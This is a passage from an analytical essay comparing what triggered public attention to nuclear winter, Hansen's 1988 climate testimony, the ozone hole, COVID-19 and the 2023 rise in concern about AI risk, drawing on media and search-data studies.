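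Most of this holds up. Sagan and his co-authors had circulated the work for months, and *Science* had accepted the paper by the time he went public, so he did not bypass peer review. The appeal to the Academy was weaker, since its study did not come out until December 1984. Review by invited colleagues is also no substitute for publishing a paper that hostile experts can criticize. Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* article with the principle that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others. By that standard he would have done better to wait until *Science* published the paper in December 1983, though he would have lost the audience of *The Day After*.

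The campaign also tied the science to Sagan and his politics. AIP calls the scientists' aim "frankly political" because they wanted to strengthen the movement for cutting nuclear arsenals. It notes that one could usually guess people's opinion of the calculation from their opinion of disarmament. When Congress took up the subject in 1984, Sagan debated Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the hydrogen bomb and now backed Reagan's missile defence plan.

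### What Hansen claimed

Hansen opened his statement of 23 June 1988 with three conclusions: the Earth was warmer than at any time in about a century of instrumental records; he was confident that the greenhouse effect was the cause; and the effect was already making summer heat waves more likely. The four warmest years on record had all been in the 1980s.

His memoir, Hansen (2021), *1988*, explains the arithmetic behind the "99 percent", his confidence that the warming was a real trend. Global temperature typically strays from its 30-year average by 0.13 °C in a given year, a measure that statisticians call the standard deviation. The warming of 0.4 °C was three times as large:

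0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3

If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the probability of a single year that far above the average is roughly one in a thousand, so Hansen's figure of 1 percent was more cautious. But the calculation estimates natural variation from year-to-year scatter, and a 100-year record may be too short to capture natural swings that last for decades. His evidence for the cause included faster warming in winter and at high latitudes, but he told the senators that the signal in those patterns was "at best just beginning to emerge".

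Even so, Hansen ended that part of his statement by saying without hedging that "the greenhouse effect has been detected, and it is changing our climate now". Most researchers had not gone that far. According to the memoir, the manager of a climate programme had said at a NASA meeting that morning that no respectable scientist would make such a claim, and Hansen had replied that he knew a scientist who was about to.

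Hansen showed the senators three scenarios for the growth of greenhouse gases. Scenario A assumed business as usual. Scenario C assumed "draconian emission cuts" that would end all net growth by 2000, and scenario B lay in between. The scenarios differed because of uncertainty about future emissions, not about how the climate works. He used scenario B for a series of maps of July temperatures from 1986 to 2029. The maps for the 1980s showed almost as much area cooler than normal as warmer, while those for a few decades later showed nearly all areas warmer than normal.

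### How the hearing came about

After a hearing in November 1987 that few reporters covered, Hansen pointed out to the staff of Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, that the subject might get more attention in hot weather. *The Public and Climate* (2004), an earlier edition of the American Institute of Physics history, records that they moved the next hearing to the summer, when politicians who want attention do not normally hold hearings.

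The rest of the preparation was more improvised than Sagan's campaign. The day before the hearing, Hansen called Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist, to make sure the press would come, and told him to expect "a pretty strong statement". He wrote the testimony by hand on the plane and in his hotel room, with a baseball game on the radio, and finished it during the NASA meeting. Wirth read it shortly before the hearing and moved him to first among the witnesses. Before Hansen spoke, Senator Dale Bumpers announced that the testimony ought to make headlines in every newspaper in America.

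Hansen had also prepared a line for reporters but forgot to use it in the hearing. When Philip Shabecoff of *The New York Times* questioned him afterwards, Hansen told him it was time to "stop waffling" and admit that the evidence for the greenhouse effect was pretty strong. The quotation ran on the front page the next morning, under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate".

The day of Hansen's testimony was Washington's hottest 23 June on record. *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)* reports that *The Washington Post* later found a popular story about the hearing inaccurate and that Wirth himself corrected it. The story was that his staff had opened the hearing room's windows the night before so that the air conditioning could not cope. His office did deliberately choose to hold the hearing in summer.

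Hansen's numbers, like those of TTAPS, came from a peer-reviewed paper. The scientists who rebuked him objected to his claims. Jerome Namias, the country's most respected weather forecaster, was furious at the suggestion that the greenhouse effect had anything to do with the drought. Hansen had told the senators that his model tended to produce extra heat in the Midwest and the Southeast. He later conceded that this had been a mistake, because the model was too coarse to be reliable for single regions. A colleague offered to read a clarification at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, but Hansen refused to write one because he feared that the press would turn a small correction into doubt about the whole testimony.

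### Did the drought make the surge?

Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, attributed the public attention to global warming in 1988 mainly to the weather. Scientists' claims had failed to attract much attention until that year's heat and drought created what he called a "social scare". He built on Hilgartner and Bosk's model by adding the audience's willingness to listen. He argued that environmental claims succeed when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events", and that people lose interest as their worry about the event fades.

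Hansen's earlier testimony, in 1986 and November 1987, makes a good comparison because the speaker was the same. His group could "confidently state that major greenhouse climate changes are a certainty" and expected the warming to become apparent within a decade or so. *The Public and Climate* describes the result as a minor stir among people who already followed the subject. In November 1987 newspapers were full of news about a severe winter storm. Even in March 1988, *The New York Times* ran the news that the 1980s were the hottest years on record only on an inside page.

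By June 1988, drought threatened crops across the United States, and reporters were already speculating about the cause. That summer the Mississippi fell so low that barges could not move, and Yellowstone National Park burned. The number of articles on climate listed in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, tripled between spring and autumn. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. Some of that increase may only reflect that "global warming" was beginning to replace the term "greenhouse effect", but this would not explain the increase in magazine articles on climate. In a September poll, 58 percent of Americans recalled having heard or read about the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981.

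All this fits Ungar's account well, and so does the Toronto climate conference at the end of June, which reporters attended in unexpected numbers because of the heat. But the weather wasn't the only thing that had changed since November. Hansen had gone from predicting a visible greenhouse effect to announcing that it had arrived, a stronger claim that made a better headline. The public had meanwhile learned from the ozone hole that industry could damage the atmosphere on a global scale. The available counts also compare whole years or seasons, so they can't separate the effect of Hansen's testimony in June from that of the hot July that followed.

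The drought was probably necessary for a surge in 1988, but it was hardly sufficient, because farmers could put a dry summer down to bad luck. Hansen, a NASA director, gave reporters a cause in a sentence they could print, just when they were looking for one. The testimony and the weather together meet the definition of a trigger better than either does alone.

### A sky nobody had seen and a summer everyone had

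The story was so powerful because it linked global warming to that summer's drought, a link Hansen had disclaimed. The Associated Press put his disclaimer in the first sentence of its report, but by Hansen's account most newspapers and television programmes had him blaming the drought on global warming. The following Sunday he took two large dice to a television studio to explain what he meant. One represented the climate of 1951 to 1980 and had two red sides out of six for hot summers. The other represented the climate at the end of the century and had four. The extra red sides make red more common over many throws, but a player cannot say that they caused any particular red throw. Hansen's explanation was good, but it had to compete with weeks of pictures of dying crops.

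Sagan had no such pictures. His evidence came from dust storms on Mars, volcanoes and a computer model, and his images were a magazine painting and someone else's film. Ungar's rule about real-world events therefore fits 1983 only loosely, since the closest thing to an event was a fear that people already had. Nuclear winter shows that a warning can attract wide attention without any visible harm, at least if a celebrity presents it and it is tied to an existing fear.

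Because the two warnings had different kinds of support, they were also open to different kinds of doubt. Only a new calculation could undermine the nuclear winter warning, and critics produced several within two years. Public belief in global warming now depended partly on the weather. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, who also testified to Congress in that period, worried that people who came to believe in the greenhouse effect during a heat wave would dismiss it in the next cold, wet season, and the winter of 1989 was particularly cold.

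## Observed damage: the ozone hole in 1985 and COVID-19 in 2020

Observed damage is harm or loss that someone has recorded rather than forecast, such as deaths in a hospital or a falling reading on an instrument. It evidently needs something else before it draws attention, though it should be the simplest kind of trigger because nobody has to trust a model to believe it. American, British and Japanese researchers all had strangely low ozone readings from Antarctica before May 1985, but hardly anyone else knew. In mid-February 2020, people searched for news of the coronavirus less than they had at the end of January, although far more people were dying of it.

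### The October readings at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey measured ozone at Halley Bay with a Dobson spectrophotometer, named after the British physicist who took the first such measurements in Oxford in the 1920s. The instrument stands on the ground and compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly than the other. Leaving aside the light that air scatters, the ratio of the two is

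R = R₀ · e^(−k·m·X)

where R₀ is the ratio above the atmosphere, k the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths, m the length of the sun's slanting path compared with a vertical one, and X the amount of ozone overhead. The observer reads off R and calculates X.

Researchers give X in Dobson units (DU). An average column of air holds 300 DU of ozone, equivalent to Sagan's 3-millimetre layer. The method needs sunlight, so the measuring season at Halley runs only from the end of August to mid-April, according to *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985*, a dataset description from NERC, the research council that funds the Survey.

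The British Antarctic Survey quotes Dobson's recollection that the first spring's readings, in September and October 1956, were about 150 units lower than he expected from measurements at Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. This was a natural difference between the poles. NOAA puts Antarctic spring values in the 1950s at around 300 DU, which is the baseline for measuring the later loss. The decline began in the late 1970s, and in October 1983 ozone over Halley fell below 200 DU for the first time.

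The three British scientists worked to rule out an instrument fault as the cause of the drop of about 100 DU. They allowed for an error of 30 DU either way, which they called very generous. They had replaced the spectrophotometer in January 1982, and both the old instrument and the new one showed October values far below March values, a gap absent from the 1957 to 1973 readings. The instruments had worked at nearly the same temperature in both months, so temperature could not explain the gap.

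The discovery came partly from clearing a backlog of ozone measurements. Staff had calculated ozone amounts with slide rules and logarithm tables, and the backlog covered the decade in which the decline began. Shanklin wrote the programs to process it. His graph of the lowest 11-day average in each spring finally convinced the team that the fall was systematic. At about the same time, the Survey was considering ending the ozone measurements at Halley to save money, because nothing seemed to be changing.

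### Why the models missed it

Forecasts of ozone loss came from one-dimensional models for 30° N, roughly the latitude of Cairo, so they did not include a polar winter. Farman and colleagues pointed out that people accepted the results by default as estimates for the whole globe.

Chemists also wrongly expected chlorine to do most of its harm some 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone to lose. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that chemists therefore expected the global total to fall by only about 1 percent per decade, too little to detect against natural variation for ten years or more. At that rate, a layer of 300 DU would lose 3 DU in ten years. The layer over Halley had lost about thirty times as much in less than a decade, because the reactions on polar clouds take place much lower down, where most of the ozone is.

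### What NASA did with its data

Three people with a ground instrument were the first to publish evidence of the ozone hole, even though NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. The popular explanation is that NASA's software threw the low readings away. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, still tells students that scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

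Richard McPeters, who headed the NASA team that processed the data, denied this in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. He traced the story to a television interview in which a colleague who had not been working on ozone processing gave a wrong answer. The software flagged readings below 180 DU as possibly wrong but never deleted them. That threshold seemed reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

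There was also a technical reason for a limit. The program calculated the amount of ozone from reflected ultraviolet light, starting from 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles' total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 DU, and the calculation became unreliable far outside that range.

NASA processed its data about nine months late, so it did not reach the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. The number of flagged readings jumped. The team ruled out a failing satellite and looked for a ground station to check against. The only Antarctic station with published data was at the South Pole, and its data showed a normal 300 DU. Its operator had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. Accurate values from the Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following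 August, and the British paper appeared between those dates.

McPeters and his colleague Pawan Bhartia were defending their own work, and Farman was more critical. In an oral history quoted by RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, he said that about 70 percent of one October's data had been flagged and that no one was looking. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies recalls plotting, in 1978, the places where the program failed. Most were over Antarctica, and senior scientists argued about them for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion. But the Prague summary supports McPeters on the main point, because it reported "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984. NASA was slow, partly because of bad luck, but it had found the loss before reading about it in *Nature*.

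Others also missed chances to identify the ozone hole. Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from the Japanese station Syowa at a conference in Greece in 1984, but few people noticed. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU, but his letter went to a centre that launched balloons and did not handle the satellite data. The British did not send their readings to the international archive, where the satellite team would have found them. A single low reading means little without a long record to compare it with, and the people who had that record were not talking to the satellite team.

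### From a graph to a hole

Farman thought anyone could see the problem by looking at his graphs. He and his colleagues set the falling October ozone averages above the steady ones for February, and shortened the time axis so that the fall looked steeper than in an early draft. They also plotted CFC concentrations upside down, so that rising CFCs ran alongside falling ozone. Shanklin was slightly surprised that the journal allowed it.

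Scientists reacted quickly, but relatively few news outlets noticed the paper, according to *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017). Grevsmühl attributes this partly to the graphs, which showed what had happened above one remote station. Editors were also hard to interest in distant places. The World Resources Institute, a policy research organisation, published a report on tropical forests in October 1985. Its head of media relations later told the Los Angeles Times that most reporters had replied that there were no tropical forests in the United States (*‘Greenhouse Effect’*, 1988).

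The satellite map changed the coverage. Bhartia showed it in Prague in August 1985, and it caused a stir among ozone researchers meeting in Salzburg later that month. Rowland, one of the two chemists who had warned about CFCs in 1974, borrowed a copy there and gave it to *The New York Times*. The newspaper printed it on page B21 on 7 November, six months after the British paper came out.

NASA's maps combined about 140,000 measurements a day into a single picture. Contour lines joined places with equal amounts of ozone and artificial colours marked the differences, which made a gradual thinning look as if it had a sharp edge. *The New York Times* simplified the picture further, to a black patch over the continent. According to RealClimate, its article was the first to use the word "hole" in public, some months after Rowland coined it. Farman thought that the word had come from a NASA press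 release and *The Washington Post*, and that no one quite admitted to coining it. Scientists have since defined the hole as an area with less than 220 DU.

NASA's map established that the ozone loss covered a continent, which the readings from Halley could not do. The word "hole" made the loss sound dangerous, even to people who don't know what a Dobson unit is, because it suggested a gap in a shield. Neither the map nor the word indicated the cause. Grevsmühl notes that NASA's maps left out the chemicals and the countries that released them, both of which mattered more to anyone deciding what to do.

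Many magazines and newspapers then printed such images. The German weekly *Der Spiegel* ran several stories in 1986 and put the ozone hole on its cover in August 1987. Senators saw the maps at hearings. In 1988 Michael Oppenheimer, an atmospheric physicist at the Environmental Defense Fund, told the Los Angeles Times that the hole "woke everybody up" to the fact that humans could destroy the systems that support life.

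Some of the later coverage probably appeared because diplomats were meeting, not in response to the hole itself. In *Good press, bad press*, Howland (2006) examined more than 1,000 articles on ozone and climate change from two news agencies and *The New York Times*. He concluded that the timing and structure of the arguments about ozone paralleled the political success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs.

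The *Nature* paper was therefore a weaker trigger than its fame suggests. Without it, Bhartia would still have shown his map in Prague three months later. The map, or another like it, is a stronger candidate because wider coverage began only after newspapers had it. However, it first appeared on an inside page, and attention took another year or two to build, which weakens the case that it was the trigger.

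### How two expeditions settled the cause

In late 1985 nobody had shown that CFCs caused the hole. The resemblance between two curves on the British graph proved nothing by itself. Besides chlorine, two explanations were in play:

- **Rising air.** The circulation might have changed, so that ozone-poor air from the lower atmosphere welled up into the stratosphere each spring.
- **The solar cycle.** An active sun might have produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and these also destroy ozone.

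Farman thought he had already ruled out a change in atmospheric circulation, since balloons over Halley showed no change in winds or temperatures. Shanklin objected to the solar explanation because the Halley record spanned more than one solar cycle and showed no earlier collapse. Neither argument persuaded everyone. The chlorine explanation also had a problem, because the gas reactions described in 1974 were too slow in the lower stratosphere to destroy so much ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon, a chemist at NOAA, and her colleagues suggested that reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles could release the chlorine.

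That August, Solomon led a small expedition to McMurdo, the main American station in Antarctica. From the ground, her team and others detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the lower stratosphere at roughly a hundred times the expected level. ClO forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. The researchers also found very little nitrogen dioxide, whereas the solar explanation required high levels. But instruments on the ground measure a whole column of air, so they could not show that ozone disappeared exactly where the chlorine was.

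NASA flew aircraft into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile in August and September 1987. One was an ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, which could cruise inside the ozone layer. On the flight of 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, chlorine monoxide rose to hundreds of times its normal level as the plane crossed into the hole, and ozone fell sharply there. Plots of the two gases were nearly mirror images, even in their small fluctuations. In August the plane had found high chlorine monoxide but still plenty of ozone, as one would expect if the chlorine came first and needed several weeks of sunlight to destroy the ozone.

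The aircraft also measured less nitrous oxide inside the hole than outside. This gas comes from the ground, so rising air would have carried more of it up. The lower level showed that the air had been sinking.

Chemists could by then explain how the chlorine kept going in a place with few free oxygen atoms. Two ClO molecules join, and sunlight splits the pair:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

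The freed chlorine then destroys more ozone. On 5 October 1987 the satellite recorded 109 DU, the lowest value up to then. Ten years after the discovery, *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (1995) stated that chlorine from CFCs was the dominant cause of the ozone loss and that the October average for ozone was still falling.

So the public learned about the damage almost two years before scientists were sure of its cause. The recorded ozone loss was enough to get attention, perhaps because the spray-can scare of the 1970s had already made people suspicious of CFCs.

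### Official alarm in January 2020

The cause of COVID-19 was known within weeks. Many accounts treat the WHO's announcements as the moments when the world started paying attention, which makes it hard to separate official alarm from public attention.

The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern. China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January. The committee met again a week later, and the head of the WHO declared the emergency on 30 January. By then China had confirmed almost 8,000 cases and 170 deaths, while the rest of the world had about 100 cases and no deaths.

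Official alarm does not seem to have been the trigger, because attention did not stay high while the emergency continued. Artur Strzelecki's *The second worldwide wave of interest in coronavirus since the COVID-19 outbreaks in South Korea, Italy and Iran* (2020) used Google Trends data from 15 January to 24 March. Worldwide searches first peaked on 31 January, the day after the declaration, and then fell. A second wave, six times as big as the first, began on 21 February and peaked on 16 March.

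The WHO's declaration alone does not explain even the small January peak in searches. Italy and Britain announced their first cases on 30 and 31 January, and the United States said it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Searches declined in February, although the PHEIC remained in force throughout the month.

### Lombardy and the week of 11 March

On the night of 20 February, doctors in Codogno, a town in Lombardy, diagnosed COVID-19 in a 38-year-old man who had not been to China. Italy reported its first death from the disease the next day, and on 23 February the government sealed off eleven towns with a total of about 50,000 inhabitants. By 11 March the country had 827 deaths, and its whole population was under lockdown.

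The second wave of searches began on the day the Italian outbreak became news. Searches rose worldwide, and most of the people searching lived far from Lombardy, so the deaths did not have to be physically close to prompt searches. It may have mattered more that the virus was now spreading far from China, in a rich country with good hospitals, and that those hospitals were filling up.

Ana Bento, Thuy Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of distance more directly in *Evidence from internet search data shows information-seeking responses to news of local COVID-19 cases* (2020). American states announced their first cases on different dates between January and March, so the researchers could compare searches before and after each announcement. Searches for "coronavirus" rose by about 36 percent the next day and returned to their earlier level within a week or two. This response to nearness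 was real but small compared with a sixfold difference between two waves. The study also concerns first cases, most of them not fatal, so it does not show how people would respond to a first local death.

The effect of any single event on 11 March is harder to judge, because a daily count of searches cannot separate the effects of events a few hours apart. At midday, American time, the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. That evening President Trump announced a ban on most travel from continental Europe, the National Basketball Association suspended its season after a player tested positive, and the actor Tom Hanks said that he had the virus.

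Searches kept rising for another five days, until 16 March, as Spain and France closed restaurants and then confined people to their homes, and the American government advised against gatherings of more than ten. The WHO made no comparable announcement in that time. People now had practical reasons to search, such as finding out whether their children's school would open on Monday.

Surveys show how high attention was, but not what raised it. Between 10 and 16 March, 51 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were following news of the outbreak very closely, and another 38 percent fairly closely. Between 19 and 24 March, 57 percent said they were following it very closely. Pew had no comparable figure for January, so its surveys don't show when attention rose.

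People may have responded to news coverage more than to deaths or decrees. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Reddit and Wikipedia* (Nicolò Gozzi, Michele Tizzani and colleagues, 2020) compared online activity in Italy, Britain, the United States and Canada with news coverage and case numbers, and found that news coverage mainly drove the activity. But journalists were reporting the deaths and decrees, and a correlation between coverage and online activity cannot show what would have happened if journalists had covered the same outbreak less.

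The PHEIC declaration triggered at most a brief first wave of attention. The outbreak in Lombardy fits the definition of a trigger much better for the larger wave that followed, and the restrictions in March then drove attention to its peak. Officials still mattered because they ordered those restrictions, including school closures, which affected families more directly than the declaration did.

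### Damage at a distance

Nobody lives permanently in Antarctica, and the few dozen people at the Halley research station could not feel that the ozone above them had thinned. The skin cancers that doctors feared would appear years later and mostly elsewhere. The public knew about the thinning only through instruments, and it became a news story only after NASA had turned the measurements into a picture and someone had called it a "hole". The scientists could choose when to release the picture and what it showed.

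People whose relatives were in hospital or whose workplaces had closed experienced COVID-19 directly and didn't need a specially designed image to picture it. In January 2020, however, the disease was almost as remote from most of the world as the ozone over Halley. People outside China knew it from case numbers, footage of empty streets in Wuhan and experts' statements, and their interest faded within days.

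## What started the surge of attention to AI risk in 2023

Like nuclear winter, an AI catastrophe was only a forecast when attention to it rose in 2023. But anyone with an internet connection could try the technology, and some of the people who had built it were warning against it. The product's release and the warnings could each have triggered the surge, but their effects are hard to separate because they came within six months of each other.

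### A product people could try

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies one likely word at a time. More than a million people used it in the first week and 100 million within two months, according to *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023). TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and in March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10 percent. People who tried both models could see the improvement without having to trust an expert's forecast.

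News coverage of AI grew before the best-known warnings of 2023. Karanouh collected headlines about AI from 100 popular outlets and counted 748 in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* also reports that online coverage picked up in January and February, and that television stations began to air chatbot stories almost daily. The pause letter came out on 22 March, so it cannot have started this rise.

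Attention to AI had surged by February, but most of the early coverage was about business rather than catastrophic risk. "Google" appeared 476 times in the headlines Karanouh studied and "stock" 396 times, compared with 52 for "ethic". Software designed to judge the tone of social media posts rated about four in five headlines as positive or neutral. On television, the business channel CNBC ran the most stories. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suspected that journalists covered chatbots so heavily partly because the tools could change their own work.

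### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, issued the pause letter on the initiative of its president, the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, according to *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025). A pause would have delayed GPT-4's successors but left GPT-4 itself in use. No pause had happened by the end of May.

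Hinton's departure from Google made news at the start of May. He had spent decades working on neural networks, the type of program behind ChatGPT, and newspapers called him a "godfather of AI". In one headline, he warned that AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. People took his warning seriously because he had helped to invent the technology and had given up a job at a company that profits from it.

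The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence put the danger from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, along with the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) attributes the statement's brevity to the signatories' differences over what the threat might look like and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

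The statement's brevity also suited reporters, who could print the whole text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* lists *The New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the outlets that covered it. But the statement came late in the surge. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day it was released, introduced it as "yet another warning", which suggests that attention to the danger was already high.

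### How the news described AI before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language websites without paywalls, including the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles were published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release and contained 49,120 sentences about AI.

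The researchers then used frame semantics, which describes words by the kind of situation, or frame, they evoke. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes a situation with a speaker, a message and a topic. A program labelled the frames in every sentence, and the researchers picked out those related to danger, such as warnings, risks, weapons and theft. Two people also read 400 randomly chosen sentences that contained such a frame.

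| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger-related sentences with AI as the source of danger (first reader / second reader) | 35% / 31% | 64% / 67.5% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

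Coverage therefore grew to more than six times its old level, although the paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold. This growth accounts for most of the increase in articles with a danger-related frame, which rose from about 50 a month before ChatGPT (37.7 percent of 132) to about 377 afterwards (44.8 percent of 842). If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the number would still have reached 317. Part of the rise in the share may reflect longer discussions of AI, since each article mentioned AI a third more often and so had more chances to include such a frame. Danger-related frames also rose by about a quarter as a share of all frames, a measure that avoids this problem.

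The content did become darker, and the share of frames about warnings tripled. Most of the new discussion of danger, however, was about fraud, abuse and cheating on school exams. By one reader's count, sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13 to 28 percent of all sentences about danger.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, and writers often use the term when they discuss loss of control. The number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share of the coverage did not change. The term is a poor measure of attention to catastrophe, because even the extinction statement refers only to "AI". The unchanged share is therefore weak evidence that the warnings did little to redirect the coverage.

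### Short-term and long-term risks

Evidence from Sweden also shows that attention grew more for mundane dangers than for existential ones. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched newspapers for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. They classified 31 as arguing about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 as arguing about long-term ones, meaning hypothetical or existential threats. The other 32 did not focus on an argument about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common from January 2023, but those on short-term risks increased much more.

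Academics wrote 8 of the 11 long-term pieces on their own and two more with people from industry. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. Politicians, campaign groups and the computer scientists wrote none. With so few pieces, a single determined author can change the result, and opinion pieces show what contributors wanted to argue rather than what reporters covered.

Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), media researchers at the European Commission and Parliament, found little sign of the warnings in news coverage. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they reported that monthly coverage in mainstream media was twelve times as high in June 2023 as in 2022. An algorithm sorted the articles into main topics for each peak month. The topics for June were business and education uses, ChatGPT, corporate partnerships and the European Parliament's proposed rules. The extinction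 statement was not among them, and coverage peaked in January 2024 without a comparable warning. But the search only found articles with "generative AI" or a similar technical term in the title or opening lines, so it could easily have missed a story headlined "AI could wipe out humanity".

Studies also disagree about the tone. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues rated fewer than 30 percent of mainstream articles as negative. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) reports a figure of 46 percent for articles on generative AI from an analysis by Fabrizio Gilardi, Gohdes and three colleagues. They identified four narratives about AI:

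- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** developers should move fast, because the benefits are large and the risks minimal.
- **Immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve attention before speculative dangers.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

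Even a reliable figure for the tone of articles would not measure attention to catastrophe, because an article about deepfakes and one about extinction both count as negative.

### What these counts cannot show

Comparing two six-month periods cannot show which event in the second period made the difference. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causality, but they consider the main trends, above all the rise in coverage, almost certainly due to ChatGPT's release. That is plausible for the volume of coverage but less certain for the darker content. Their second period includes ChatGPT, the new Bing, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure. The period ends on 31 May 2023, so the extinction statement could affect only its last two days. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were already making news in the summer of 2022, so the first period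 was not a quiet baseline. The researchers also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise.

Finer data would help only partly. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 for *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. According to Bruinsma and colleagues' summary, coverage jumped with both technical breakthroughs and policy debates, as we would expect if ChatGPT and the warnings each drew attention. A better test would count only articles about extinction or loss of control, day by day, and compare the days before and after each warning. Even that would not show how reporters would have treated the same warnings without ChatGPT.

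### The warnings before ChatGPT

Earlier warnings offer a rough answer to that question. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" the same year and still called it an existential risk in 2017. Hawking was then one of the best-known living scientists, and Musk was also a celebrity.

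These warnings made news but did not start a surge like the one in 2023. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched English-language news for items that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found just over 2,000 between 2005 and early June 2023. That is nine or ten a month on average, although interest picked up from around 2017. The search missed many articles about killer robots because they didn't use that exact phrase, so the true number is higher. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study, finished well before ChatGPT, that found growing concern about loss of control in 30 years of *New York Times* coverage.

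This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Hansen's testimony in 1987 and in 1988, because the warnings had changed as well as the circumstances. In 2014, the heads of the leading AI companies had not joined Hawking and Musk in their warnings, and Hinton had not yet spoken out. Still, the comparison suggests that famous names alone were not enough to start a surge of attention.

The warnings of 2023 were also partly a result of ChatGPT and the model behind it. The pause letter asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than a month before the letter, a Swedish opinion piece accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that programs like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI. ChatGPT therefore best fits the definition of a trigger, because without it there would probably have been fewer warnings and a smaller audience for them. The warnings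 in turn probably drew attention to extinction that would otherwise have gone to cheating, fraud and share prices, but the news studies are too coarse to show how much.

### Why would a company warn against its own product?

Many critics thought the warnings were motivated by money. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science (*Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*) that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A technology that could end humanity sounds powerful, which helps to sell it. Some critics also suspected companies of seeking rules that would burden smaller rivals, or of distracting regulators from exploited workers, stolen data and discriminatory algorithms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats the charge of distraction and adds the growing concentration of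 economic and computing power to the neglected problems.

Musk's conduct gave the critics a good example to cite. He signed the pause letter in March, but by April he was promoting his own rival to ChatGPT and had bought 10,000 of the processors used to train such systems.

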